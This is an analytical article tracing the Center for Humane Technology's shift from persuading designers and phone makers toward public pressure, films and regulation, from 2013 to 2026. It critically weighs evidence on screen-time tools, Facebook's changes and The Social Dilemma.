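# How the Center for Humane Technology changed its strategy, from persuading designers to public pressure and law

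## Persuading designers and phone makers, 2013 to 2017

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design their products, at first social media and more recently artificial intelligence too. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, founded it in 2018 with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. It grew out of Harris's earlier campaign, Time Well Spent, whose slogan meant that people should judge a product by whether they value the time they spend on it. CHT now works mainly through public awareness and policy, which it calls its "dual strategy" in *Humane Product Design*.

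Harris at first expected designers to build products differently once they understood what those products did to people. By the end of 2017 he no longer expected this of companies that depend on advertising, and he was looking to phone makers to step in.

### The attention economy and persuasive design

The attention economy is the market in which companies earn money, mostly from advertising, by holding people's attention. Harris encountered it while running Apture, a start-up whose software let readers of a website highlight something on the page and learn more about it. He had recruited his team of 12 with the promise of helping people learn, but the customers were publishers such as *The Economist*, which wanted readers to stay on their sites for longer. Harris (2017) told a Stanford audience in *Making Technology Less Manipulative* that the company came to judge everything it did by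 whether readers stayed longer. The industry term is engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks and return visits. Harris thought the heads of Facebook and Twitter were in the same position, with far more money at stake. They might sincerely want to connect people, but their companies' share prices depended on attention.

Persuasive design is product design meant to change what users do. Harris had studied it at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab under the psychologist B. J. Fogg. *The Binge Breaker* (Bianca Bosker, 2016), a profile of Harris for *The Atlantic*, describes a common technique, the variable reward, in which messages and "likes" arrive at unpredictable times, so people keep checking for them, much as gamblers keep pulling a slot machine's lever.

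Harris's favourite example was the Snapchat streak, a count of the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other something. A teenager with a streak of 150 days does not want to lose it. In his TED talk *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, Harris (2017) said that children going on holiday give their passwords to as many as five friends to keep their streaks going. Bosker traces such stories to research that Emily Weinstein, then a Harvard doctoral candidate, shared with Harris. The research concerned "some teenagers", and Bosker does not say how many.

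Harris told the TED audience that persuasion is ethical only when the persuader and the person being persuaded share a goal. At Stanford he applied this test to a streak in a meditation app. Someone who wants to meditate every day also wants a record of the days, so the goals match. Snapchat, by contrast, wants its users to open the app daily, while the users want to keep up with their friends. He also objected to the unequal knowledge involved, because children do not know that engineers picked the technique to influence them.

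The test is harder to apply than the meditation app suggests. A listener at Stanford defended streaks because they help friends feel connected, and Harris granted that some users surely have that experience. But he replied that users absorb the company's goal and come to want the streak for its own sake. If he is right, asking users what they want cannot show whether their goals match the company's. Somebody has to separate the wants users would endorse on reflection from the wants the product gave them, and Harris did not say how. Nir Eyal, a consultant who teaches companies to build habit-forming products, rejected the complaint, telling Bosker that asking firms to avoid these techniques amounts to asking them not to make their products fun. He accepted a duty to help people who are genuinely addicted, but expected everyone else to adapt, as earlier generations had adapted to new media.

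### The slide deck at Google

Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris joined the Gmail team. While his colleagues spent months refining the app's look, he worried about choices such as making a phone buzz for every new email, which would interrupt people billions of times. In 2013 he wrote a 144-page slide deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which the psychologist Paul Marsden later transcribed in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*.

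Much of the deck is a list of five human weaknesses, each with a question for designers. For example, people misjudge how much time a click will take, so Harris asked whether a product could help them forecast it. The other four weaknesses are the pull of unpredictable rewards, the fear of missing something, the loss of any pause before acting, and the way stress weakens self-control. Harris asked Google to batch notifications into digests by default and to hold back unimportant ones. He also wanted a team to set ethical standards for design across the company, as an existing team did for visual style.

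Harris had already described the main obstacle in the deck. Successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, he wrote, so they cannot stop without giving up growth. He thought start-ups were too small to change this, and that change could "only happen top-down", from large institutions that set the defaults for millions of people. Google set the rules for notifications on more than half of the world's mobile phones. He thought it also had "fortunate incentives", because a search engine makes money by answering people's questions and letting them get on with their lives. That is a fair description of search but a poor one of YouTube, which Google also owned. By November 2017 Harris was counting Google, because of YouTube, among the companies whose share price depends on keeping people watching.

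Harris sent the deck to about ten colleagues. The next morning, by his own account, 150 people had it open at once, and later that day 450 did. Larry Page, who ran the company, heard about it in three separate meetings. Bosker writes that more than 5,000 employees eventually read the deck and that Page discussed it with Harris a year later.

The premise that spread furthest was that very few people make these choices. In the 2013 text, "a handful of designers" at Google, Apple and Facebook shape how millions of people spend their attention. Harris later used larger numbers. On the TED stage in April 2017, he spoke of a hundred people in a control room and a billion minds. At Stanford that November, he spoke of 50 designers and two billion people, and gave this as the message of the original deck. He offered no count behind any of these figures, and "50" is best read as meaning "very few".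 The premise was still important to his strategy, because a campaigner can hope to reach all the decision-makers if there are so few. It did not show whether those people were free to decide differently, which Harris spent the next three years finding out.

CHT writes in *The CHT Perspective* that Harris was already Google's design ethicist when he wrote the deck. Harris says he got the job afterwards, when an executive who had seen the slides gave him a corner of a New York lab, and that he chose the title himself. There he studied what it would mean to influence people ethically. He told Bosker that he ran into "inertia" because teams had product schedules to follow and put fixing obviously broken tools ahead of rethinking the ones that worked. Chris Messina, a designer at Google at the time, remembered "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work." Some colleagues thought Harris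 wanted to ban people from social media, or only wanted fewer notifications.

Mamie Rheingold, who organised a question session with Harris at headquarters, was kinder and credited him with opening a conversation across the company. Marsden goes further and treats the wellbeing dashboard that Google added to Android in August 2018 as the culmination of work the deck began, though he does not document the steps in between. Harris had already left Google in December 2015.

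### The designers' oath

Outside Google, Harris tried to organise designers across the industry through Time Well Spent. In 2016 he was its only employee and paid for it himself. Volunteers helped him, as did Joe Edelman, who had done much of the research behind it. Harris's main proposal was a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, an idea that goes back to a comparison with doctors in the 2013 deck. Designers who took the oath would promise not to exploit users' psychological weaknesses and to restore "agency", Harris's term for people's control over their own choices.

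He told Bosker that the industry also needed "new ratings, new criteria, new design standards, new certification standards", and he had a sketch of how most of these might work:

- For ratings, he had experimented with software that records how many hours a week a person gives to each app and then asks which hours were worthwhile. The pooled answers could produce a leaderboard to shame apps that addict people without satisfying them.
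- For design standards, he and Edelman were writing a playbook of good practice. Harris showed audiences prototypes of the sort of thing he meant, such as an inbox that asks how long you want to spend on email and reminds you when you go over. Another was a "focus mode" for Gmail that holds messages back until you have finished concentrating but lets emergencies through.
- For certification, he wanted a Time Well Spent label comparable to the organic label on food. His early candidates included Calendly, which schedules meetings, and f.lux, which tints screens to protect sleep.

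Unlike an oath, which relies on the conscience of a company's employees, a label relies on its customers to influence the company. Harris expected labelled products to cost more at first, as organic vegetables do, and suggested a version of Facebook at $7 a month. He admitted this "creates a new inequality", but hoped mass-market firms would follow later, as Walmart had with organic produce.

The oath seems to have remained a proposal. Bosker reported in 2016 that Harris was still developing it, and she named no company that had adopted it. The Los Angeles radio station LAist reported in *Do software designers have an ethical obligation to make their products less addictive?* that Time Well Spent was calling for the oath, but did not give its wording. CHT's current guidance for people who build technology is a set of seven principles, including treating human psychology as a design constraint.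 CHT does not ask anyone to swear to them, and its account of its own history does not mention the oath.

The nearest evidence on whether an oath would have changed anything concerns a written code. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure".

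The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or for professionals. In one dilemma, participants had to decide whether to copy company data onto a personal drive to keep working at home. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who saw the code said they would, compared with 6 of the 56 who didn't see it.

This is only moderate evidence against the idea that good wording changes conduct. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and they note that a larger sample might have shown an effect. The comparison group had also been told that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measures only what the text adds to a general reminder. An oath that designers swear publicly in front of colleagues might influence them more than a page they read once. Several earlier experiments in other fields had found fewer unethical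 choices where a code was present, while others had found no effect.

One result in the same study hints that knowing about real cases might work better. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal behind one dilemma said they would write software to cheat a test, while some of the other students said they would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the link could have another cause.

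### Why Harris turned to Apple

Harris also had doubts about relying on conscience. His years at Google had convinced him that companies would change only if users demanded it, and he told Bosker that his best chance was to get users "riled up" about how products manipulate them. Public pressure was part of the plan two years before CHT existed. Edelman put more hope in engineers, who might refuse to work for firms they thought unethical.

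Neither route deals with the problem Harris had noted in 2013, that a company showing restraint may lose to its competitors. At TED, he used autoplay as an example. YouTube starts the next video automatically and gains a little of people's time. Netflix sees its share shrink, so it autoplays the next episode, and then Facebook has to autoplay the videos in its feed.

An example with two imaginary apps and invented numbers illustrates the logic. Ten million people use both app A and app B, each for 30 minutes a day, and advertisers pay $1 for every 1,000 minutes. Both apps have streaks, which account for 5 of the 30 minutes. If only A removes them, its users spend 25 minutes there and, because B still has streaks, spend 4 of the 5 saved minutes on B. If both apps remove them, people spend the saved time on something else.

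| | A earns per day | B earns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep streaks | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Only A removes them | $250,000 | $340,000 |
| Both remove them | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Acting alone costs A $50,000 a day and gives B a lead of $90,000, which B can spend on features that draw away more of A's users. A's managers can work this out in advance, so they keep the streaks whatever they think of them. Harris made the same point to Axios in April 2019, in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"*, saying that if companies change at different times, the first to do so "will just get killed". His remark leaves out a second difficulty, shown in the bottom row of the table. When both firms act together, neither falls behind, but each earns less than before. A company that sells attention therefore has a reason to resist a rule that applies to every company,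 as well as a reason not to act alone.

Users might sometimes reward restraint, though the argument above assumes they don't. Facebook told Bosker that it aimed for the quality of the experience rather than time spent, and that it had recently changed its feed to penalise clickbait after surveying users. A listener at Stanford complained of spending more time on YouTube than before and liking it less, and a calmer rival might win over such a user. So "killed" is too strong as a general rule. It fits best where a feature keeps people using it whether or not they enjoy it, and Harris gives streaks as an example.

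Another listener at Stanford asked how anyone could get Snapchat to drop streaks without hurting its market position. Harris answered that you can't, so "you have to go up a level" to the companies that make the devices and platforms, such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung. They set what he called the choice architecture, the arrangement of screens and alerts through which every app reaches its users, and he thought their business models left them free to change it. A phone maker's rule would also apply to all apps at once, so no app would be at a disadvantage for changing first.

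His requests were fairly general. He wanted home screens and notifications designed around what people want on reflection rather than on impulse. He also wanted more use of voice assistants, earphones and watches, which let people do one thing without offering them an endless feed. Fortune (2018) reported that in March 2018 he was still asking a health-industry audience how to convince Apple to design a phone that interrupts people less often. At Stanford he had mentioned governments as the other possible route, without elaborating.

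The appeal to device makers was top-down, like the 2013 deck, but it targeted companies whose incentives looked better than Google's. Apple was a reasonable choice because it earns most of its money from selling devices. The other companies on the list were weaker choices. In April 2019 Roger McNamee, an early Facebook adviser who had joined Harris's campaign, told Axios that Microsoft and Amazon, like Google and Facebook, had business models "pretty well baked into the problem". He expected a constructive response from people inside Apple. But even if Apple cooperated, changes to home screens and notifications would have a limited effect. A new setting might silence Snapchat's alerts, but teenagers would still see the count of days when they opened the app.

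## Screen-time tools, design guides and why CHT wanted more, 2017 to 2019

Harris's complaint reached a mass audience in April 2017, when he gave his TED talk and appeared on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. The talk has since drawn more than three million views on TED's site. In the script of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), Harris says that his slide deck led to no changes at Google. CHT did not exist when the programme aired, but it later wrote in *Humane Technology on 60 Minutes* that the programme had introduced its work to the world.

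### The launch of CHT and "Truth About Tech"

CHT launched in February 2018 with a campaign called "Truth About Tech", in partnership with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on children's use of media. The main aim was to press the industry to make its products "less intrusive and less addictive", especially for children, according to the launch statement, *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018). James Steyer, who ran Common Sense, expected parents to join in demanding change once they learned how companies take advantage of their children.

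Harris had paid for Time Well Spent himself, and this campaign had far more money. Common Sense contributed $7 million and CHT raised more. UPI (2018) reported that the advertisements would target 55,000 public schools. Axios' *Backlash builds against Big Tech for targeting kids* (2018) reported that Comcast and DirecTV donated another $50 million in media and airtime for this and similar projects. It also noted that telecoms companies had recently become opponents of the technology industry. The donors may therefore have had their own reasons to help. Common Sense promised to inform "more than 80 million" consumers, but these people already used its advice, so the figure is the campaign's possible audience, not the number of people it persuaded.

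The partners still wanted to enlist technologists from across the industry and write "Standards of Ethical Design" with them. They also promised to pursue regulation of companies that manipulate their users. The plan therefore included public pressure, design and law from the first week, but most of the money went towards reaching parents and schools.

### What the companies changed

Facebook had taken up Harris's slogan a few weeks earlier. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he wanted people's time on the site to be "well spent". The company began to favour posts from friends and family in the News Feed, its main stream of posts, and to show less from publishers and brands. The reduction covered only their "non-advertising content", as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018) noted.

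At the end of the month Zuckerberg announced that an earlier change, which showed people fewer viral videos, had already cut use of Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5% of the total, or two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. WBGO's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) also includes his commercial reason for the policy, which was that people put up with advertisements when they are interacting with friends but tend to skip a viral video if they see an ad.

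This complicates Harris's argument about competition, in which lost time means lost income. If some minutes earn much more than others, a company can give up the least profitable ones and lose little income. Facebook's advertising revenue grew by nearly half in 2017, but Facebook made the video change only towards the end of the year, so the annual figure cannot show how much revenue the change cost. Worried investors drove the shares down 4%.

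In February 2018, Harris called device makers like Apple and Samsung "perhaps our only hope" in an interview published as KCUR's *Former Google Executive Warns Smartphones Keep Us Hooked*. Apple announced its screen-time tools that June in *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018). Google, whose Android software runs on Samsung's phones, described similar tools in *Android P*. Facebook and Instagram followed in August with the tools Ranadive and Ginsberg (2018) presented in *New Tools to Manage Your Time on Facebook and Instagram*.

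| Company | What the 2018 tools did | What they left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Reported time in each app, notifications received and how often a person picked up the phone. Let users set a daily limit for an app. Let parents set limits for a child and block most apps at chosen hours. | What an app does while it is open |
| Google | Showed a similar dashboard. Greyed out an app's icon when its time ran out. Silenced alerts and faded the screen to grey at bedtime. | YouTube's recommendations and autoplay |
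| Facebook and Instagram | Charted daily use of each app. Gave a reminder after a chosen number of minutes. Muted push notifications for a while. | Advertising, "likes" and the endless feed |

Nearly all of these tools were optional. Facebook's users had to find them on a settings page, and they could cancel the reminder at any time. Harris had been asking since 2013 for better defaults, which also reach people who never open a settings page. Instagram came closer to his ideas with the message "You're All Caught Up" in its feed, because it gave people a stopping point they didn't have to ask for.

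### Whether public pressure caused the changes

Harris gave his explanation to podcaster Kent Bye in July 2019, in *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*. During three years at Google and about a year afterwards, he had given talks, approached academics and celebrities, and asked the Android team for several specific changes, but nothing happened. Then Apple, Google, Facebook and Instagram put features on more than a billion phones, and he thought they had done so "just through public pressure".

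In a *60 Minutes* story, Ramsay Brown, co-founder of a start-up called Dopamine Labs, described an app he had made that imposed a 12-second wait before any social media app would open. He said that Apple refused to distribute it in January 2017 because it would not accept apps that encouraged people to use their iPhones less. Seventeen months later, Apple was promoting its own tools for that purpose. If Brown's account is right, Apple changed its position quickly, which is hard to explain by plans it already had.

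But Apple was also hearing from two shareholders, an activist investment firm and the pension fund for California's teachers, which together owned about $2 billion of its shares. On 6 January 2018, JANA Partners and CalSTRS (2018) sent its board an open letter asking for a committee of experts, help for outside researchers, better parental controls, an explanation of those controls for parents, and annual progress reports. They suggested letting parents limit screen time, restrict use to certain hours and monitor what a child does. Apple's June announcement covered all three suggestions, but not the committee or the annual reports.

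Apple promised new features as soon as the investors' letter appeared, according to Business Insider's *Apple didn't know that activist investors wanted it it take on child*. CHT launched a month later, so "Truth About Tech" cannot have caused the promise. When the tools arrived, the investors wrote in *NEW Letter from JANA Partners and CALSTRS to APPLE INC* (Rosenstein, Mastagni and colleagues, 2018) that Apple "took a huge step in meeting that challenge".

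The investors' praise is weak evidence that they deserve the credit, because they had an interest in declaring success. In January, TheStreet (2018) had quoted a Columbia academic who thought Apple would be "an easy win" for them because it likes to be seen as a good corporate citizen. Apple had offered some parental controls since 2008, and the investors acknowledged that it might already be working on more.

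The investors also drew on the critics. JANA and CalSTRS pointed to former insiders who had publicly described social media as addictive by design, and to newspaper reports of growing distrust of the industry. A month later Harris cited their letter on the radio as a sign that companies faced "legal risk", although the investors had written about goodwill and long-term value and had not mentioned lawsuits. Most likely, public criticism, in which Harris was a leading voice, prompted the investors to act and made Apple receptive, and the investors then supplied a list of things to build. If so, Harris was right about public pressure in general, but there is little evidence that CHT's own campaign was a cause.

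Pressure from employees probably mattered at Google too. Later in the same conversation, Harris told Bye that Google had needed "both the external and the internal pressure", rather than "just" public pressure. Some of Android's tools also look like his proposals. He had recommended a grey screen in a February 2018 radio appearance, and in 2019 Google added a "Focus mode", the name he had used for a Gmail prototype. His explanation is weakest for Facebook, which had claimed since at least 2016 to value the quality of people's experience over time spent, and had a commercial reason for the change.

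### How far the tools reduce use

A usage chart shows people how long they have spent on an app, while a limit interrupts them. The best evidence is about limits. In 2020, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment, which they summarise in The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). They recruited 1,933 American adults, who installed a tracking app on their Android phones, and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

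The economists let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Most people who ran out of time could get more only after a delay. The economists varied the delay up to 20 minutes, and gave some people no way to override a limit. They also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. The payments tested whether social media is habit-forming. If it is, people who cut down for money should still use it less after the money stops.

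The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. The economists estimated that digital addiction, meaning habit together with failures of self-control, accounts for about a third of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. So limits that were hard to override removed a little less than half of the use attributed to addiction.

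The limits on ordinary phones are easier to escape. *60 Minutes* had shown that a short wait could be a product in itself, but Apple and Google did not include one. An iPhone user can dismiss a limit for the rest of the day, and the small study *App Limits Bar* (2020) counted how often its participants chose "no limits today". Google wrote in *Technology for today's world* that you cannot use an app once your time is up "unless you cheat!" Most phone owners also have to find the setting themselves, whereas the economists showed it to their participants. For both reasons, the average iPhone or Android owner would probably save less than 22 minutes. Children may be different, because they have to ask a parent for more time, but the experiment included only adults.

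It also doesn't show whether charts have any effect, because the comparison group had the same tracking app without the limits. The 22 minutes therefore measure what the limits added. In 2019, Google reported in *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* that app timers had helped people keep to their goals more than 90% of the time, and that people who used the bedtime mode spent 27% less time on their phones at night.

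These figures are weak evidence that the tools changed people's habits, because people who turn on a bedtime mode have probably already decided to cut down. People can also meet a goal without changing anything. Someone who watches YouTube for 40 minutes a day and sets a 60-minute timer will keep to it almost every day.

### Why Harris called them "baby steps"

Harris was surprised to have achieved even this much, but he described the features to Bye as "baby steps". He did not count them as the kind of success CHT needed, mainly because the companies' incentives had not changed and advertising still rewarded every extra minute of use. A chart of use is much closer to a warning label than to a change in those incentives. When a radio interviewer asked in 2018 whether CHT wanted to be the equivalent of a cigarette warning label, Harris said no. He wanted to "completely change the incentives",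 for example by having people pay for Facebook through subscriptions.

Harris also thought the tools wrongly put the burden on users. When someone opens YouTube to watch one video and stays for two hours, he argued, a system with vast amounts of data about what keeps people watching has picked every video after the first, yet the viewer blames a lack of self-control. Setting a timer doesn't stop YouTube from getting better at predicting what will keep that viewer watching.

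The experiment partly supports him, since even strict limits left more than half of the problem in place. It also suggests he was too quick to reject the tools. If 48 minutes is a third of people's use, 22 minutes is about 15%, a large effect for a phone setting. Apple and Google could make their limits harder to override without waiting for Facebook to find a new business model.

By 2019, CHT was campaigning about polarisation and conspiracy theories as well as screen time, as part of what it called "human downgrading". Time limits don't control what people watch, so someone could keep to 30 minutes a day and spend all of it on conspiracy videos.

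### What became of the appeal to designers

CHT continued to address designers, but with less hope that they could solve the problem alone. Harris described design to Bye as "aspirational pressure" that would work alongside policy and public awareness by showing the world that better products are possible. In 2017 he had spoken of 50 designers. He now thought that about a thousand people had to change what they were doing, including regulators and people building alternatives to the big platforms.

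CHT's website offered a humane design guide, a PDF that teams could use to assess their own products. Harris mentioned it with some irony, because he had just warned that nobody becomes ethical by ticking boxes in a PDF. He said that a check at the end of a project comes too late and that ethics "has to be built in". He also admitted that there was no obvious set of better designs that companies were refusing to use.

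Harris instead suggested that designers ask what protections a part of life had before software took it over. He gave the example of Saturday morning cartoons, saying that American children's television used to have "stopping cues", a few seconds of black screen in which a child could think about getting a snack or talking to a parent. YouTube took over much of that audience without keeping the pause. A designer could put it back, but by Harris's account the old protections were rules for broadcasters and did not depend on any one designer's goodwill.

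CHT later also produced an online course. By September 2026, the menu on its *Youth Toolkit* page listed the course under "Legacy Resources", along with the toolkit and a guide to controlling one's own use of technology.

The design work that the Center for Humane Technology now promotes is mostly about AI. CHT measures how AI products affect people psychologically and socially, and tries to make the public aware of the harms. It also develops alternative designs that "product teams can build and policymakers can legislate". Writing designs for lawmakers as well as companies addresses the competition problem, since a law would bind a company's rivals too. Some academic researchers had also begun to aim their work at regulators. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), an evaluation of self-control tools for Facebook, ends by calling for open research that regulators can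 use. In describing its design work, CHT does not name any company that has adopted one of its designs or any legislature that has required one.

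## Films and talks for the general public, 2019 to 2026

On 23 April 2019 Harris presented CHT's next big idea, "human downgrading", at a jazz hall in San Francisco. CHT used the term for addiction, polarisation, isolation and misinformation, which it saw as one connected set of harms. Harris blamed all of them on companies' competition for people's attention. Axios reported that many of the 300 people there were academics, nonprofit leaders and long-standing critics of the industry, and that a few were from Apple, Google and Twitter.

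### Why CHT wanted a new name

The slogan "Time well spent" had described the problem as one of time, and the companies had responded by adding timers. "This isn't about addiction, it's not about time," Harris told the Associated Press that July, in an interview carried by Sentinel Colorado. He wanted people to see addiction, outrage and election manipulation as predictable results of the same competition.

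CHT explained why the problem needed a name in *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, a statement from around the middle of 2019. It argued that without a name, people work separately on different scandals, and as they deal with one problem, another appears. Shared language would let them press for one agenda. Harris also thought that politicians in Washington were arguing about the wrong things: privacy and the size of the companies. A smaller Facebook that protected people's data would still have a reason to keep them scrolling if it depended on advertising.

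"Time Well Spent" had given CHT some reason to believe that a slogan could influence companies. Casey Newton, in *The leader of the Time Well Spent movement has a new crusade*, written for The Verge, credited it with giving product managers a shorthand and speeding up the screen-time tools of 2018. But Zuckerberg had also adopted the slogan without changing Facebook's advertising. "Human downgrading" is harder for a company to adopt because it describes a harm. Harris still used the old phrase at the launch, where he said he wanted companies to compete in a currency "closer to Time Well Spent", according to KQED's *Former Techies Find New Work as Technology Detox Activists*.

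Newton thought a single cause for so many problems was "a reach", and CHT's evidence was patchy. Its statement cites research in which each moral-emotional word in a tweet raised the retweet rate by 17%, and says that recommendations account for 70% of viewing on YouTube. These figures support the claims that outrage spreads well and that recommendations matter. They aren't evidence about attention spans or teenage depression, and they can't separate the platforms' effect on politics from that of television or the parties themselves. Because CHT groups all these harms under one name, evidence for one can seem to support the rest, which makes the gaps easy to miss.

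### The 2019 agenda and the 1,000 people

CHT's agenda had three parts. First, designers should learn as much about human weaknesses and relationships as about technology. Second, AI that can predict what will hold someone's attention should have a fiduciary duty to that person, the strict obligation a doctor or lawyer has to act in the interest of those who depend on them. CHT took this to mean a ban on advertising models that exploit such knowledge. Third, CHT wanted new incentives. Harris told the Associated Press that CHT's policy aim was to make the existing business model more expensive and the alternatives cheaper, and he again suggested a paid version of Facebook, now at $8 a month.

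Harris was less specific about products. A Reuters report published by VOA, *Technology Ethics Campaigners Offer Plan to Fight 'Human Downgrading'*, gives two of his examples. Apple and Google could reward developers whose apps help users, and Facebook could suggest that someone who shows signs of depression call a friend who had been supportive before. This would require Facebook to infer depression from people's behaviour, the kind of predictive power that worried him, so the idea makes sense only if the fiduciary duty is in place first.

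CHT compared downgrading to climate change, with the encouraging difference that "only about 1,000 people need to change what they're doing." CHT gave no count or list of names to support this figure, as with Harris's earlier figures for designers. In the same statement, CHT also assigned tasks to nine groups, including shareholders, journalists, tech workers and voters. The two ideas are compatible if about 1,000 people make the decisions and everybody else puts pressure on them. By then, Harris was saying clearly that the companies were "not going to do it voluntarily".

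CHT called social media an "uncontrollable digital Frankenstein". It cited a report that Facebook had four Burmese speakers to monitor 7.3 million users in Myanmar. If company leaders cannot control what their systems spread, changing their minds is not enough. They would have to replace the recommendation systems and probably the advertising model, and shareholders might remove them before they could do so.

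### The leverage points framework

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) later ranked the ways of putting pressure on the industry. It started from an essay by the systems theorist Donella Meadows, which lists 12 leverage points, or places in a system where intervening can change how the whole behaves. Simon Fraser University's *Places to Intervene* dates the essay to 1999. Meadows's list runs from the weakest, numerical settings, to the strongest, the mindset behind the system. CHT cut it to six, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

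| Leverage point | CHT's example |
|---|---|
| Platform changes | Prompt users to read an article before they share it |
| Internal governance | Pay staff bonuses for users' safety and well-being instead of engagement |
| External regulation | Pass laws that set safety requirements or create liability for harm |
| Business model | Charge subscriptions on a sliding scale |
| Economic goal | Turn Facebook into a public benefit corporation, which answers to more than its shareholders |
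| Operating paradigm | Shift public attitudes to social media, as happened with cigarettes |

CHT's page is undated, but the framework probably comes from around October 2021. That month CHT published *A Conversation with Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021), an interview with a former product manager who had disclosed internal company documents. The interview's notes cite Meadows and announce the #OneClickSafer campaign, whose page on CHT's site uses the same framework.

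The campaign asked Facebook to remove the reshare button once a post had been shared twice. People could still copy and paste the post, but that would take more effort. According to CHT, Facebook's researchers had found this more effective than the billions of dollars the company spent on finding and removing harmful content. Yet CHT puts this kind of change at the bottom of its ranking, because Facebook would still earn money from engagement and have the same reason to build other features that spread content quickly.

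Public attitudes are at the top of the framework because they affect everything below them, as CHT explains in *Solutions Overview*, which has a later version. Over several decades, the public went from seeing cigarettes as "cool" to seeing them as deadly. If attitudes to social media changed in the same way, some people would use it less. Voters would also support stricter laws, engineers would be warier of working for the companies, and investors would expect lower profits.

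CHT says that difficulty rises with leverage, so a campaigner can't decide where to spend money from the ranking alone. Suppose a design change would cut some harm by 4% and has an even chance of adoption, while a change in attitudes would cut it by 50% but has a 2% chance of happening within ten years. On these invented numbers, the design change would cut the harm by 2% on average and the change in attitudes by only 1%. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent, because taxes, smoking bans and warning labels helped turn people against cigarettes. The change in attitudes was therefore partly a result of regulation, which CHT ranks lower. CHT does allow for this by saying that the levers interact and that people should use several at once.

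### *The Social Dilemma*

CHT's largest attempt to change public attitudes was *The Social Dilemma*, a docudrama that Netflix released in September 2020. The director, Jeff Orlowski, had begun working with Harris and CHT in 2018, before CHT introduced the idea of human downgrading. CHT writes in *Awareness in Action* that the film features its "core analysis" of the race for attention. In the film, former employees of the big platforms explain how algorithms encourage addiction and how companies collect personal data to target advertisements. *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (Barnet and Bossio, 2020) describes the film's account of data collection as fairly accurate.

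The audience was certainly large, but the figures vary:

- Exposure Labs, which produced the film, reports 38 million households and more than 5,000 organised screenings.
- CHT gives more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries, which would mean about 2.6 people in each of those households if all of them watched at home.
- Harris later said 150 million, as quoted in Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?*.

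When the film was temporarily free on YouTube, Harris told SHOOTonline that 2.3 billion people now had access to it, though that is only the potential audience. The timing also helped. Irina Raicu, in *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity*, pointed out that the film arrived after months of pandemic restrictions, when people had complained of running out of things to watch.

Over the film's closing credits, the interviewees suggest turning off notifications and deleting apps. This advice puts the burden back on users, which was Harris's own objection to screen-time tools. Barnet and Bossio found that the film "falls short of providing a tangible solution". On its website, CHT goes further and asks citizens to take stories of harm to local news media and their representatives. Its theory is that publicity forces companies to spend money on reducing harm, which makes their business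 models less attractive to investors.

### Facebook's reply

In a seven-point rebuttal, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), Facebook complained that the film included no current employees or experts who disagreed with it, and relied on people who had left the companies years earlier. The complaint about missing views is fair, because the film presents itself as an explanation of how the industry works. The complaint about old information became much weaker a year later, when Haugen, who had worked on civic misinformation at Facebook, came forward. She said the company's researchers had found safety improvements that it did not adopt for economic reasons.

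Facebook said it had removed more than 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and had found over 94% of them before anyone reported them. The 94% is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up. On polarisation, Facebook replied that the problem is older than social media and that most of what people see is everyday content from friends and family. Both points can be true even if the smaller share of posts that are political still does damage, but they count against the stronger claim that the race for attention is *the* cause of polarisation.

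Facebook also noted that Netflix used an algorithm to recommend the film. The filmmakers answer on their website that streaming customers pay for what they watch, so the business model is better aligned with customers' interests. That is consistent with CHT's view of subscriptions, but Harris had used Netflix as an example of a company that competes for people's time through autoplay. A subscription service still has a reason to keep customers watching, because those who stop may cancel. Charging for Facebook would therefore weaken the incentive to hold people's attention but not remove it.

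Orlowski had compared the apps to drugs, but he told TheWrap that the word "addiction" was "not the point". His point was that companies had designed the apps to bring people back. This narrower claim is easier to defend, though most products are also designed to bring people back.

### Whether the film changed anything

Audience figures don't measure whether people thought or acted differently afterwards. People who choose to watch a documentary about the dangers of social media may already be worried. A good test would randomly assign people to watch the film or something else, then survey both groups' views and measure their phone use some months later. CHT's account of the film's impact relies instead on its reach, its awards and the people who have cited it.

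CHT's most important claim is that the 42 state attorneys general who sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023 "directly cited" the film as a catalyst. CHT also says that people routinely mention the film when they argue for school social media bans and for design codes that protect children. If the attorneys general did credit the film, that is better evidence of its influence than viewer numbers, because they had the power to act. But CHT does not quote them, and an official who already wants to sue has good reason to mention a film that voters have seen.

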